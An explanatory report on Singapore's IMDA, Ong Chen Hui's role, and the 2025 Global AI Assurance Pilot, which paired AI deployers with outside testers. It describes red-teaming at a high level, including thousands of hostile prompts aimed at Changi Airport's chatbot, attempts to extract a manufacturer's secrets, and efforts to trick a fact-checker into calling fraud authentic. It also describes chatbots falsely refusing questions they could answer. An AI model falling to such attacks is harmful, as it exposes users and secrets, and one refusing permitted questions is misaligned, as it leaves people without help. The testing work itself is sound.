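# Ong Chen Hui, Singapore's market for independent AI testing and the Global AI Assurance Pilot

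## Ong Chen Hui and Singapore's move to independent AI testing

Ong Chen Hui is an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industries. Since 2022 IMDA has published software and guidance for testing how AI systems behave, and it is now trying to build a market of independent firms that sell this testing. The main trial of that idea, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, ran from February to May 2025. IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) with 16 specialist testers.

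Ong runs the part of IMDA that built its testing tools, but most public statements about the programme came from ministers and from colleagues elsewhere in the agency. Few of her own remarks are on record.

### Ong's post and background

Ong heads IMDA's BizTech (Business and Technology) Group as its assistant chief executive, according to the Singapore Government Directory's *BizTech Group* page and the group's own page, last updated on 20 November 2025. Her background is in cybersecurity. *Dr ONG Chen Hui*, her first-person profile for the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), lists degrees from Berkeley and Stanford, a doctorate in computer science under the Singapore-MIT Alliance, and past work in malware analysis and security monitoring. Before IMDA she worked at DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation, and was regional chief technology officer of Trustwave,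 a security company in the Singtel group, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Chen Hui ONG* (2025). Her work at Trustwave included research into weaknesses in operational technology, the computers that run factories and utilities, according to RSA Conference's *Ong Chen Hui*. Cybersecurity companies routinely pay outsiders to attack their systems and report what they find, and IMDA now wants something similar for AI.

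Sources differ on how much of AI Verify, IMDA's first testing toolkit, is Ong's own work. The organisers of Singapore International Cyber Week, a conference that listed her as a speaker, credited her with developing both AI Verify and Project Moonshot, a later toolkit for generative AI. The Singapore Conference on AI credited her only with launching AI Verify. Ong herself says she leads the engineering teams that develop such products, and her account is the most believable. In the programme for its 2024 *ATxAI* conference, IMDA credited Ong with developing AI Verify but also described Thomas Tay, an assistant director in her group, as responsible for developing it.

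Her group contains laboratories, an engineering cluster, an emerging technologies office, a business team and a technology policy unit, according to IMDA. The Singapore Government Directory's *AI Governance & Safety* page lists the team that handles AI governance and safety under a different group, the Data Innovation and Protection Group. An IMDA policy paper on AI is therefore poor evidence of what Ong thinks, even where it concerns tools her teams built.

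### IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit body that IMDA owns outright, according to *Shameek KUNDU* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), a profile of the foundation's executive director. IMDA set it up in June 2023 because methods for testing AI were immature and it wanted outside help. In the launch release, available as Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023), IMDA wrote of a need to "crowd in the best expertise" from industry and research. The foundation reported that its membership grew from 60 organisations to more than 120 within a year. Members included model developers, companies that use AI, and testing firms.

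Under AI Verify Foundation's published membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a Governing Committee, and these representatives elect the chair. The committee advises on strategy and on which tools to develop next, and the chair breaks ties. Ong, an IMDA official, was chair by the middle of 2024. The member companies have none of the rights that company law gives to the members of such a body, so the foundation remains IMDA's subsidiary.

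One of the foundation's stated missions is to provide a "neutral platform" for work on testing. That description is fair with respect to rival testing firms, since none of them controls the foundation. It is weaker in other respects, because the government owns the foundation and its members include both firms that sell tests and firms whose products need testing. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, so the public can learn little from them about what Ong has argued for as chair.

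### Self-assessment, third-party testing and accreditation

AI assurance is evidence about how an AI system behaves, gathered and reported so that others can decide whether to rely on it. Reporting the evidence matters as much as gathering it, because a list of faults that a developer keeps private may be useful to the developer but does not help customers decide.

A bakery that sells bread as nut-free can swab its own counters and check its own ingredients. This is self-assessment. It may be careful and honest, but the customer has only the baker's word. If the baker sends loaves to an outside laboratory, that is third-party testing, which means testing by an organisation other than the one that made or sells the product. A customer who doubts the laboratory can check whether it is accredited, meaning that a recognised body has examined its staff, methods and equipment and formally declared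 it competent. Accreditation does not cover the bread itself, and an accredited laboratory may report that a loaf is full of nuts. The baker can also still choose which loaves to send.

With AI, it is also less clear what to test. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which many products run. Users interact with an application, which combines the model with a company's data, instructions, filters and workflow. A model can do well on general tests and still fail inside an application. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026) describes a model that misread a medical report mentioning a "collateral ligament". The model took "collateral" to be a financial instrument, and all the analysis that followed was wrong. A tester would be unlikely to find that fault without trying the system on medical reports.

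The organisers of *Tech Talk*, a 2026 Asia Tech x Singapore session on the subject, say that credible testing must suit its context, be transparent, be updated regularly and allow independent verification. A company testing itself can meet most of these conditions but has trouble with the last, because outsiders need a way to check the result without trusting the company.

### From a self-testing toolkit to outside testers

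Singapore began with self-assessment. Before 2022, its government had published a voluntary framework for AI governance, a self-assessment guide and collections of examples, but no tests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, the government took this light-touch approach because it saw AI as important to the economy and did not want to stifle investment, and because it expected a country of Singapore's size to follow global rules more than to set them.

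Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced AI Verify at Davos in May 2022. The government offered it to companies that wanted to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner" (Ministry of Communications and Information, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, 2022). According to *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the first version covered eight principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, robustness, fairness, accountability and human oversight. Process checks for all eight required a company to produce evidence, such as a risk assessment or a record of where its data came from. The software also ran technical tests on the model for explainability, robustness and fairness.

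In the toolkit's fairness test, the company named the sensitive attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, and the software compared the model's output with known correct answers to see whether those attributes contributed to bias. Everything ran on the company's own machines, which made the toolkit easier to adopt because neither the model nor the data had to leave its premises. Although the calculation was objective, the company chose the attributes and benchmarks, and it had the most to gain from a good result. A lender that named sex but not age would have received a report with nothing in it about age.

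IMDA's officials said that AI Verify set no ethical standards and did not guarantee that a system was safe or unbiased. In *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI*, Yeong, Lee and Tan (2023) called voluntary self-assessment "a start". The OECD article used the same phrase and listed who else would have to take part: third-party testing services, consultants for companies without the skills to test, researchers, and certification bodies that would approve testers' reports and certify claims about AI models. Outside testing was thus part of the plan almost three years before the pilot. The scheme that Singapore later announced, described in the Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), accredits the testing firms but does not certify the AI systems.

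More than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM, took an interest in AI Verify's international trial, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. AI Verify cannot test generative AI, according to the same page. Part of the difficulty is that software can mark a loan-sorting model's answers right or wrong, while a chatbot's paragraph can be accurate, misleading and rude all at once.

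IMDA and the foundation turned to that problem in October 2023 with the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, a programme for trying out tests on real products. (The Global AI Assurance Sandbox of 2025 is a separate programme.) The 2023 sandbox came with a catalogue that sorted existing testing tools by what they tested and how, and recommended a baseline set. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and AI Verify Foundation announce first of its kind Generative AI*, each case should, where possible, involve a model developer, a company deploying an application and a third-party tester. Participants would also develop new tests for matters specific to a country's language and culture.

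Outside testers now had a modest place in the programme. iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches generative AI evaluation sandbox* gives two reasons for bringing them in. IMDA wanted skill in evaluation to spread beyond the model developers, who then held most of it, and it wanted those developers to learn what an external tester would look for. Spreading know-how in these ways doesn't require that customers be able to rely on a tester's verdict, as a market for assurance does.

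In May 2024 the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) gave third-party testing a "complementary role" in a trusted ecosystem, citing finance and healthcare as precedents. In the same week, IMDA and the foundation demonstrated Project Moonshot, which combines benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with scored answers) with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave). Testing with Moonshot in a later project showed that an AI tutor for science and mathematics gave unreliable answers to questions outside its subject, such as when a student asked the mathematics tutor about a science concept.

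Free tools do not make companies test, though. Lee Gang, who runs the AI provider ELGO AI, told IMDA that most providers just build and launch, and that "maybe one out of ten" even asks how to evaluate properly. Lee also said that clients offered a safety evaluation ask how they can know it is credible. These are one supplier's impressions, from an article IMDA wrote to promote its own work, and the figure is clearly a guess. Still, the clients' question is a good one, and giving suppliers better tools to test their own products does not answer it. When Teo announced the pilot in Paris in February 2025, one of its stated aims, according to IMDA, was to grow local and international markets for third-party assurance.

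### What Ong has said

At the AI Verify Foundation's first in-person meeting, on 31 August 2023, Ong presented the foundation's roadmap and opportunities for collaboration. The foundation's summary of the meeting does not quote her.

Her clearest quotation comes from the foundation's first anniversary, at the Asia Tech x Singapore conference in 2024. As chair of the Governing Committee, she announced that AI Verify had been mapped to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and announced a partnership with the Monetary Authority of Singapore to merge AI Verify with Veritas, the authority's toolkit. She said that in the coming year the foundation would work with members to "flesh out policy and tech products across relevant aspects" of the new framework for generative AI. Third-party testing is one aspect of that framework, but she did not single it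 out, and her statement is too general to count as a case for independent testers.

She came closer to stating a position on 31 May 2024, when she moderated a panel on the science of AI safety. Someone in the audience asked how anyone could enforce voluntary benchmarks, and whether they would deter bad actors. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, replied that industry had largely complied with her institute's guidance although it was not binding. Ong closed the session by stressing that AI governance goes beyond legislation, and that voluntary commitment is just as important and effective in driving innovation in AI safety. This wording comes from the organisers' summary, AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2024*, and may not be hers.

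That view fits a programme that companies join by choice, but it doesn't answer the questioner's second point, because a company with something to hide can stay out. Customers can learn a good deal from voluntary testing about the firms that take part, but almost nothing about the rest, unless customers start to treat the absence of a test as a warning.

Ong was also a moderator at ATxSummit on 28 and 29 May 2025, in the last days of the pilot, but the organisers' page, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr Ong Chen Hui*, includes no remarks by her. None of these profiles and event reports contains a statement by her on the pilot or its lessons, though she may have spoken about them elsewhere. Her documented connection with the pilot is that she led the group that built IMDA's testing tools and had chaired the committee that guides the foundation.

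## How the pilot organised independent tests

The pilot tested finished applications, not the foundation models inside them. Researchers and technology companies had focused most of their testing on models. In its main report on the pilot, AI Verify Foundation gave context and complexity as the two reasons why testing models was not enough.

Context means the job an application does and the organisation, industry and culture in which it is used. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a company running a helpdesk for its own staff. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer service chatbot to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, wanted to avoid answers that might offend Malaysian religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. CheckMate, which runs an online fact-checker, feared that attackers would trick the tool into labelling fraudulent messages as authentic. A general test of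 a model is unlikely to cover either problem. Shameek Kundu, the foundation's executive director, said the stakes are much higher in such uses than in chatbots and personal productivity tools (Damazo-Santos, *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*, 2025). Ten of the 17 applications were themselves chatbots of some kind, so the stakes depend on what people rely on a chatbot for.

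An AI application is complex because a company adds parts around the model, each of which can fail. AskMax, the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, has four main parts, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025): a filter for incoming questions, a search module that fetches airport information, a language model that writes the answer, and a final check on that answer. If the search module fetches the wrong page, even a very good model may give a traveller the wrong directions, but the final check may stop a bad answer. A score for the model alone can therefore make the application look better or worse than it is.

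Testing an application, though, helps fewer companies than testing a model, which is of some use to every company that builds on that model. A bank, for example, learns very little about its own chatbot from a test of AskMax. An application's test results also go out of date quickly. Engineers keep adding data sources, adjusting the search and switching to newer models, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025), so companies need to be able to repeat their tests cheaply.

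### Aims and ground rules

The foundation had three goals for the pilot. The first was to develop testing norms that could feed into future standards for generative AI applications. The second was to lay the groundwork for a viable assurance market, including wider awareness of what outside testing can do and a basis for possible accreditation. The third was to gather ideas for the next versions of testing software, both commercial products and Moonshot, the toolkit from Ong's group. IMDA could pursue all three without finding out whether any of the 17 applications was safe, which helps to explain how it later treated the results.

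The foundation's report announces "three ground rules" and then lists five. The online version, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, has the same five without the number:

1. The application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that handles images, sound or video as well as text).
2. It had to be live or intended to go live, which excluded proofs of concept.
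3. The exercise had to focus on technical testing, not on compliance with procedures.
4. Testers had to test the application, not just the foundation model underneath.
5. An external party had to do the testing, meaning an organisation other than the one that built or deployed the application.

The rule on technical testing was a change from AI Verify, which had relied heavily on process checks. At least one pair interpreted the rule about applications loosely. An unnamed wealth management institution had a tool that finds and summarises internal research for its relationship managers, who look after clients. For privacy reasons, the tester, LatticeFlow AI, left the institution's prompts and documents out of the assessment. It used its own data instead and concentrated on the general-purpose model behind the tool.

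### The participants

The participants came from 10 industries. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff, mostly specialists, and five served customers or the public. Twelve had a human in the loop, a person who took part in the workflow and could catch mistakes. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing.

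Five of the 17 deployers (Fourtitude, MIND Interview, Tookitaki, ultra mAInds and Unique) supply their applications to other businesses. One of the 16 testers, Ragas, gave advice without working directly with a deployer, so 15 firms did the testing. AIDX worked on three applications, and PwC and Resaro on two each.

### From pairing to case study

AI Verify Foundation took expressions of interest in February 2025, and testing ran through March and April, according to its *Global AI Assurance Pilot*. Some deployers and testers had already found each other, and the foundation matched the rest. Each deployer then defined the risks that mattered most to it, and the pair tested some of them. For each risk, the pair needed a metric, a set of inputs and an evaluator, which is the person, rule or model that scores the output.

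AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) describes one pair's work in detail. QuantPi, a German testing firm, tested Unique's software, which helps bank staff research shares and write recommendations for clients. The two companies signed a non-disclosure agreement based on an existing template and quickly agreed on what to test, but found it harder to decide how to test it. Their list of risks included advice that broke a bank's own rules, poorer advice for some groups of clients, and advisers misusing the tool for their own gain. The tests were narrower and mainly checked whether answers were accurate and stuck to the source documents.

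QuantPi worked in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept apart from real users. Unique supplied about 100 anonymised samples, and QuantPi altered them, for instance by adding typing errors, to make another 100. Unique's technical staff spent 12 hours on the work, its subject experts spent 4, and QuantPi spent 60. Running the models cost $3.60. With only 200 samples, the results had low statistical significance.

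Other pairs also had trouble with access. Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. These testers could still work if the deployer opened a connection to the application or sent them anonymised data. The wealth management institution instead had LatticeFlow AI install its software on the institution's offline system, after security checks.

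Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. Changi General Hospital and its tester, SoftServe, needed only about 30, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). Deciding what to test took so much of the time that most testers ran just a few hundred test cases.

The foundation then published its main report and a case study of each application, all listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium*. The case studies cover the risks, the design of the tests, the difficulties and the lessons. IMDA and the foundation "sought no access to the actual results" of the tests. They had observed the pairs at work and wanted to learn how deployers saw their risks and how testers designed tests for them. Some testers did not want to reveal too much about their methods or about how the applications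 worked inside. The foundation allowed for this when drafting the report, so the public description of the methods is incomplete.

### What "independent" meant

Under the ground rules, a tester was independent if it was a different organisation from the builder and the deployer. It did not have to choose the risks, bring its own data, publish anything or be assigned by a neutral party. As with AI Verify, a lender in the pilot could therefore have kept age out of its fairness test, by not listing it among its risks.

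Changi General Hospital, as the deployer, contributed much of the test of its own application, which summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up according to a medical guideline. The hospital identified the risks, selected about 100 past reports and prepared the correct answers with its medical experts. It developed the evaluation jointly with SoftServe, whose programmers would have struggled to decide on their own what a correct summary of a colonoscopy report looks like. But if the hospital's answers contained an error, the test would have marked the same error in the application's output as correct. SoftServe and the hospital had planned to check the answers for internal contradictions but did not do so during the pilot.

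The arrangement let companies have outsiders test live products for faults with little risk that a bad result would reach a regulator or a newspaper. The wealth management institution, an insurer and a manufacturer joined anonymously. Many companies would probably have stayed away without this protection, although the foundation does not report that anyone made secrecy a condition.

The foundation put similar terms in writing when it turned the pilot into the continuing sandbox in July 2025. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester, and go to IMDA or another regulator only if a participant asks and the regulator agrees. Participants publish limited details of the exercise but "not actual test results", and they can refuse to have regulators involved.

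This means nobody outside a pair can check its findings. The public cannot tell how many of the 17 applications did well, or whether any tester found a serious fault. IMDA, which was trying to identify good testing practice, also gave up the best evidence about which tests work. It could see which methods testers used, but without the results it had to rely on the participants to say whether those methods had found anything important. Deployers got evidence about how their applications behaved, but their customers could read only a description of the testing.

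Secrecy also made the results harder for participants to interpret. Unique and QuantPi had no scores from a comparable application, so they could not tell, for example, whether 0.4 was good or bad. LatticeFlow AI was testing a somewhat similar tool at the wealth management institution, and both testers measured faithfulness, or how closely an answer keeps to its sources. Even a rough comparison might have helped, but neither pair published its scores.

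Separate results for each application, next to the description of its test, would have been more useful than an average failure rate for the whole pilot. The pairs tested for different risks, with different inputs and scoring, and most samples were small, so an average would not have been meaningful even if every result had been published.

### Two testers at Changi Airport

PRISM Eval, from Paris, and Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, both tested AskMax. It therefore seems to offer the best chance to compare testers, although the two firms ran very different tests.

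| | PRISM Eval | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Provoke harmful answers | Find failures in realistic conversations |
| Risks | Six kinds of harmful content, including disinformation, hate and illegal activities | Hallucination (false or misleading answers), toxic speech, and refusal of questions the chatbot could have answered |
| Inputs | About 27,000 hostile prompts, refined by software during the test | About 100 conversations per topic, based on the airport's own information |
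| Scoring | A language model scored answers from -2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information); 3 or more counted as a failure | A separate automated judge for each risk, with people reviewing a sample |

PRISM Eval didn't test for hallucination because that requires a different method. The two tests overlap only on hateful or toxic language, which PRISM Eval tried to provoke and Guardrails AI looked for in ordinary conversation. AskMax could therefore have done well on one test and badly on the other without either firm making a mistake. Hiring two firms with different skills was a sensible way to cover more risks, but the results can't be used to tell whether the firms would agree if they ran the same test.

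Both tests of the airport's chatbot, AskMax, depended on judgement, so testers might well have disagreed about the results. Guardrails AI adjusted its automated judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched criteria it had discussed with the airport. PRISM Eval measured the average number of steps needed to get a bad answer, but the industry has no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot. The firm compared AskMax with language models on its own leaderboard, but the comparison is weak because those models lack AskMax's filters and search module. PRISM Eval's tool was designed largely for testing models, so here the pilot only partly shifted from testing models to testing applications.

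Neither the foundation's case study nor Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) gives a failure rate for either test. In the Guardrails AI article, Joe Chiu, a vice president at the airport company, says the simulated conversations helped identify "previously overlooked or under tested cases" and that the firm's risk report highlighted areas for improvement. The airport evidently learned something from an outside tester, but a satisfied client's comments on a supplier's website are not strong evidence of how much. Travellers cannot tell what the faults were or whether the airport fixed them.

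To find out whether testers agree, two firms would have to test the same version of an application for the same risk and score the answers separately. They would also have to repeat the test, since an application may answer the same question differently each time. Somebody would then need to see both sets of results. The only other application with two testers, a document search platform from ultra mAInds, does not provide such a comparison, because AIQURIS seems to have worked mainly on choosing the risks while AIDX ran standard safety tests. Some participants said they wanted standards under which "same system, two testers = same outcome", and the foundation listed this among the suggestions for future work.

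## What the pilot taught about testing norms

A testing norm is a shared expectation, not yet a formal standard, about what to test and how. To find such norms, AI Verify Foundation watched how the pairs made four choices: the risks to test for, the metric, the test data and the evaluator. It then recommended testing what matters, expecting to create test data, looking inside the application, and taking care when using a large language model as the evaluator (LLM-as-judge). It also concluded that every stage of testing needs human experts. The foundation drew these lessons without seeing the test results, and none of Ong's recorded remarks deals with the lessons.

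### Choosing the risks

Inaccuracy is the most common priority risk in the foundation's chart, listed for 15 of the 17 applications. The category includes incomplete answers and answers that change too easily when the input varies. Harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the application's use follow with nine applications each, then damage to reputation and unfair bias with five each. Deployers also gave high priority to some risks that nobody tested in the time available.

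For Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the testers, the harder part was knowing which tests to run and how to read the results. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," he said. Published lists of AI risks are long and keep changing. Many of the applications did work that nobody had tried to automate before, so there were few precedents for what counts as a bad outcome.

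Participants shortened the list of risks in two ways. PwC and Standard Chartered started from a broad risk framework and rated each risk for the bank's email-writing tool. Fourtitude and Changi Airport started from their own concerns and those of the people their chatbots serve. Using a framework is more reassuring to a compliance department. Starting from the deployer's concerns is often faster, but the company may have to justify its choices later.

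In the pilot, the deployer decided what mattered, a choice that the sound advice to "test what matters" leaves open. Early results can correct a poor first choice of priorities. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that simulated conversations at the airport revealed recurring patterns, and the team changed its priorities halfway through. A small trial round before the main test therefore seems worthwhile. When priorities change midway, the final figures no longer come from a plan fixed in advance, which makes them harder to compare with anyone else's.

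### Choosing a metric

A metric turns a risk into a number. For MIND Interview's hiring tool, the metric for bias was the impact ratio, which compares selection rates across sexes, races and combinations of the two. For Standard Chartered's email writer, one metric was how similar the tool's drafts were when it received the same input again.

Two metrics with the same name can measure different things. The foundation gives the example of faithfulness, which may mean that the source supports an answer or only that the source does not contradict it. Suppose an application answers that a fund's fees are low, but the source document has no information about fees. The answer fails under the first definition and passes under the second. Even if QuantPi and LatticeFlow AI had published their faithfulness scores, readers would have needed to know which definition each firm used.

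Accuracy tests need to count refusals separately from false statements. Verify AI tested an insurer's public chatbot on road safety and found that many of the "errors" in its accuracy score were refusals to answer, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025). The difference matters because a driver may follow wrong advice but can look elsewhere after a refusal.

PRISM Eval's scale for testing AskMax, the airport's chatbot, gave its best score to complete refusal, so a chatbot that refused every question would have scored perfectly and been useless to travellers. Guardrails AI tested for false refusals. It measured the share of refused requests that AskMax should have answered, because they were within its job and the airport's information contained the answer. Anyone who tests a chatbot for harmful content should also measure false refusals, or the deployer may just make it refuse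 more.

### Inside the hospital's summariser

Changi General Hospital's summariser extracts eight key facts from a patient's reports, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return. Before the pilot, the hospital scored the finished summaries with an off-the-shelf metric, and it wanted to know whether that score was reliable enough to replace manual review of every case. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), SoftServe built on the hospital's earlier scoring and compared it with more detailed checks:

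1. **The final output.** SoftServe compared the application's recommendation with the one that the hospital's experts considered correct.
2. **The extracted facts.** The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the eight facts came out in a fixed format. A script then compared each fact with the experts' version.
3. **The implied recommendation.** SoftServe turned the medical guideline into a fixed decision tree, a set of rules in code that always gives the same recommendation for the same facts. Running the extracted facts through it showed whether the application's advice followed from them.

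The second check matters because a good average can hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose the application extracts eight facts from each of 100 reports, and its only errors are wrong polyp counts in ten of them. It scores almost 99%, with 790 of 800 facts right, yet ten patients may get the wrong date for their next colonoscopy. Standard metrics for summaries may give every claim equal weight, but a doctor might reject a summary over the polyp count alone.

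Singapore's AI Safety Institute has since turned this into general advice. Its *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) tells evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and to retest until the deployer has fixed them.

SoftServe also found that the recommendation was sometimes right even though the application had extracted a fact incorrectly. This can happen because several criteria may lead to the same advice. For example, if one large polyp is enough to call for an early return, miscounting the small ones doesn't change the advice. But the same mistake could change the advice for a patient who has only small polyps. A test of the final output alone would have passed the first case without revealing the error that could affect the second.

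The checks also had faults, as SoftServe's code left out some unusual cases. This is a reason to have medical experts review the test as well as the application. The firm also reported that extracting facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once. But it gave no figures and seems to have used the two methods on different texts, so this is only an idea for other developers to try.

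The foundation bases its advice to look inside the application largely on this case. It also cites Advai, which refined its attacks on CheckMate's fact-checker after learning how each step fed into the next. Because the extra checks take effort, the foundation considers them most suitable for high-stakes uses.

In four of the 17 cases, participants had trouble tracing what happened between an application's input and output. Verify AI saw only the final answers of the insurer's chatbot and did not know which model produced them. It reported frequent hallucinations, a rare disclosure of a result. But it struggled to confirm them or find their causes because it could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

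### Finding or making test data

| Source of test data | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation testing | 10 | Unusual but non-hostile conversations with AskMax |
| Data specific to the application | 9 | The hospital's past reports |
| Red-teaming | 7 | Attempts to extract a manufacturer's secrets from its staff chatbot |
| Benchmarks | 5 | Standard questions that check for harmful content |

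Many pairs used more than one source. The foundation's summary lists application-specific data as the most common, but its chart shows simulation testing ahead by one. Testers used benchmarks only for general risks such as toxic content, because no standard set of questions can check whether a chatbot has read a company's own documents correctly.

Participants in 13 of the 17 cases had trouble finding or generating suitable data, by far the most common difficulty. The hospital had past reports, but its experts still had to annotate them before a script could use them. Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant and altered them, for instance by inserting numerical and logical errors. AIDX needed attacks that touched on Malaysian religious and racial sensitivities, so Fourtitude supplied sample prompts and AIDX built on them. The foundation therefore recommends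 that companies expect to create test data and budget for the work.

The kind of data also determines what the result means. Because PRISM Eval's software kept refining its hostile prompts to find AskMax's weak points, its results are useful for measuring how hard an attacker has to work but cannot show how often the chatbot fails ordinary travellers.

Guardrails AI's testing was closer to ordinary use. It created imaginary users with help from the airport's business staff and generated multi-turn conversations for them. Both the conversations and the check for false answers relied on the same copy of the airport's information. If that copy gave the wrong opening hours for a shop, AskMax could repeat them and still pass the check.

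### How much a few hundred cases can show

Most testers ran only a few hundred cases. If an application fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* cases is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

Suppose a tester runs 300 cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The tester can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough for a staff helpdesk, but a public chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day could still fail about 100 times a day. With 100 cases, such as the hospital's reports, the limit would be about 3% even if every one had passed.

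Catching rare failures takes far more test cases than the foundation's report suggests. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, wrote that it takes about 10,000 prompts per risk to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. Under the same assumptions as above, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of catching the failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. IMDA repeated the 10,000 figure in a footnote to its official guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

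Mohiuddin used the figure to argue that running huge numbers of prompts is impractical. Verify AI's test of the insurer's chatbot shows that large tests can be cheap, even though the correct number seems to strengthen Mohiuddin's argument. Verify AI ran 160,000 queries: 10,000 ordinary ones, 100,000 about driving but not necessarily covered by the chatbot's source document, and 50,000 hostile ones. It spent less than £1,000 on paid models and about 38 hours of staff time, although it also used its own computers.

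The harder problem is making the test cases informative. The formula holds only if the cases are independent and representative of real use, and 300 rewordings of ten questions provide little more information than the ten questions alone. The evaluator must also recognise failures. People can check only a small fraction of 160,000 answers, so the result depends heavily on the automated judge.

### Choosing an evaluator

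Human review and LLM judges were each used in at least 13 of the pilot's 17 applications, but the exact counts are uncertain. A table in AI Verify Foundation's main report lists human review in 14 applications, LLM judges in 13 and fixed rules in nine, while the text beside it gives 14 for LLM judges, 13 for human review and ten for rules. The foundation corrected a wrong label in the test data chart between the May and June 2025 versions but left this mismatch. The online chapter gives only the counts from the text.

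LLM judges are popular because they can assess thousands of answers for qualities that fixed rules handle badly, such as tone, completeness and cultural sensitivity. When an answer is plainly right or wrong, rules are cheaper and easier to check. Verify AI used text matching to check whether the insurer's chatbot cited the right passage, and an LLM to judge whether the answer matched the source. At the airport, Guardrails AI's hallucination judge split each answer into claims and checked them one by one, which gives a human reviewer specific claims to inspect.

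Verify AI found LLM judges "viable but unreliable" without further safeguards. It compared their decisions with those of human annotators and favoured the most consistent judges. But a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. In another guest article in the foundation's report, Leigh Bates of PwC said a judge could be biased if it used the same family of models as the application, though PwC had not observed this in its tests.

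*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers but also accepts 30% of incorrect ones. With this judge, an application that is right 95% of the time would score about 87%, while one that is right half the time would score 60%. A raw score can therefore understate a good application's accuracy or overstate a bad one's.

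The error can be corrected if people first label a sample of answers and the tester measures how often the judge gets them right. Let *s* be the raw score, *a* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The corrected accuracy is:

**(*s* + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)**

In the first example this is (0.87 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), which gives back the true 95%. However, the correction needs a fair amount of human work. In one case that Lee and colleagues calculated, narrowing the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points took about 200 labelled answers. Many whole tests in the pilot were close to that size, so experts might as well have scored every answer themselves. For a test as large as Verify AI's, labelling 200 answers would be much less work than scoring them all.

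The labelled answers also have to resemble those in the real test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that corrections can become unstable when the labelled set is small, and that a mismatch between the labelled and test sets can introduce errors that the paper's own checks would miss. A related method, in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), may not protect groups that are missing from the labelled data. For a chatbot like Fourtitude's, a judge adjusted on general examples of offensive language may still miss an insult that any Malaysian would recognise. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) notes that which answers are acceptable in Malaysia depends partly on local custom and law.

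The official advice on LLM judges has become a little more cautious. In 2025 the foundation called them "often necessary", but Singapore AISI now tells evaluators not to treat them as the default.

Automated judges reduce the hours that experts spend on scoring, but experts still have to choose the risks, define a good answer, label examples, check the judge and interpret the results. The foundation found that companies accept this in theory but underestimate how much time it takes. In four cases, participants struggled to get that time. The hospital's doctors were too busy to label new examples each time someone improved the application. A deployer that plans to retest regularly therefore needs to reserve its experts' time in advance.

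### Observed practice and tested results

Most of the pilot's lessons come from observed practice. The counts show what testers chose to do under time pressure, and the reported difficulties are good evidence of where the work is hard. The recommendations are plausible advice from experienced people, but the foundation did not test them by comparing methods. For example, it did not have one team start from a risk framework and another from the deployer's worries to see which found more serious faults. Its report also does not establish that simulation testing finds faults that application-specific data would miss.

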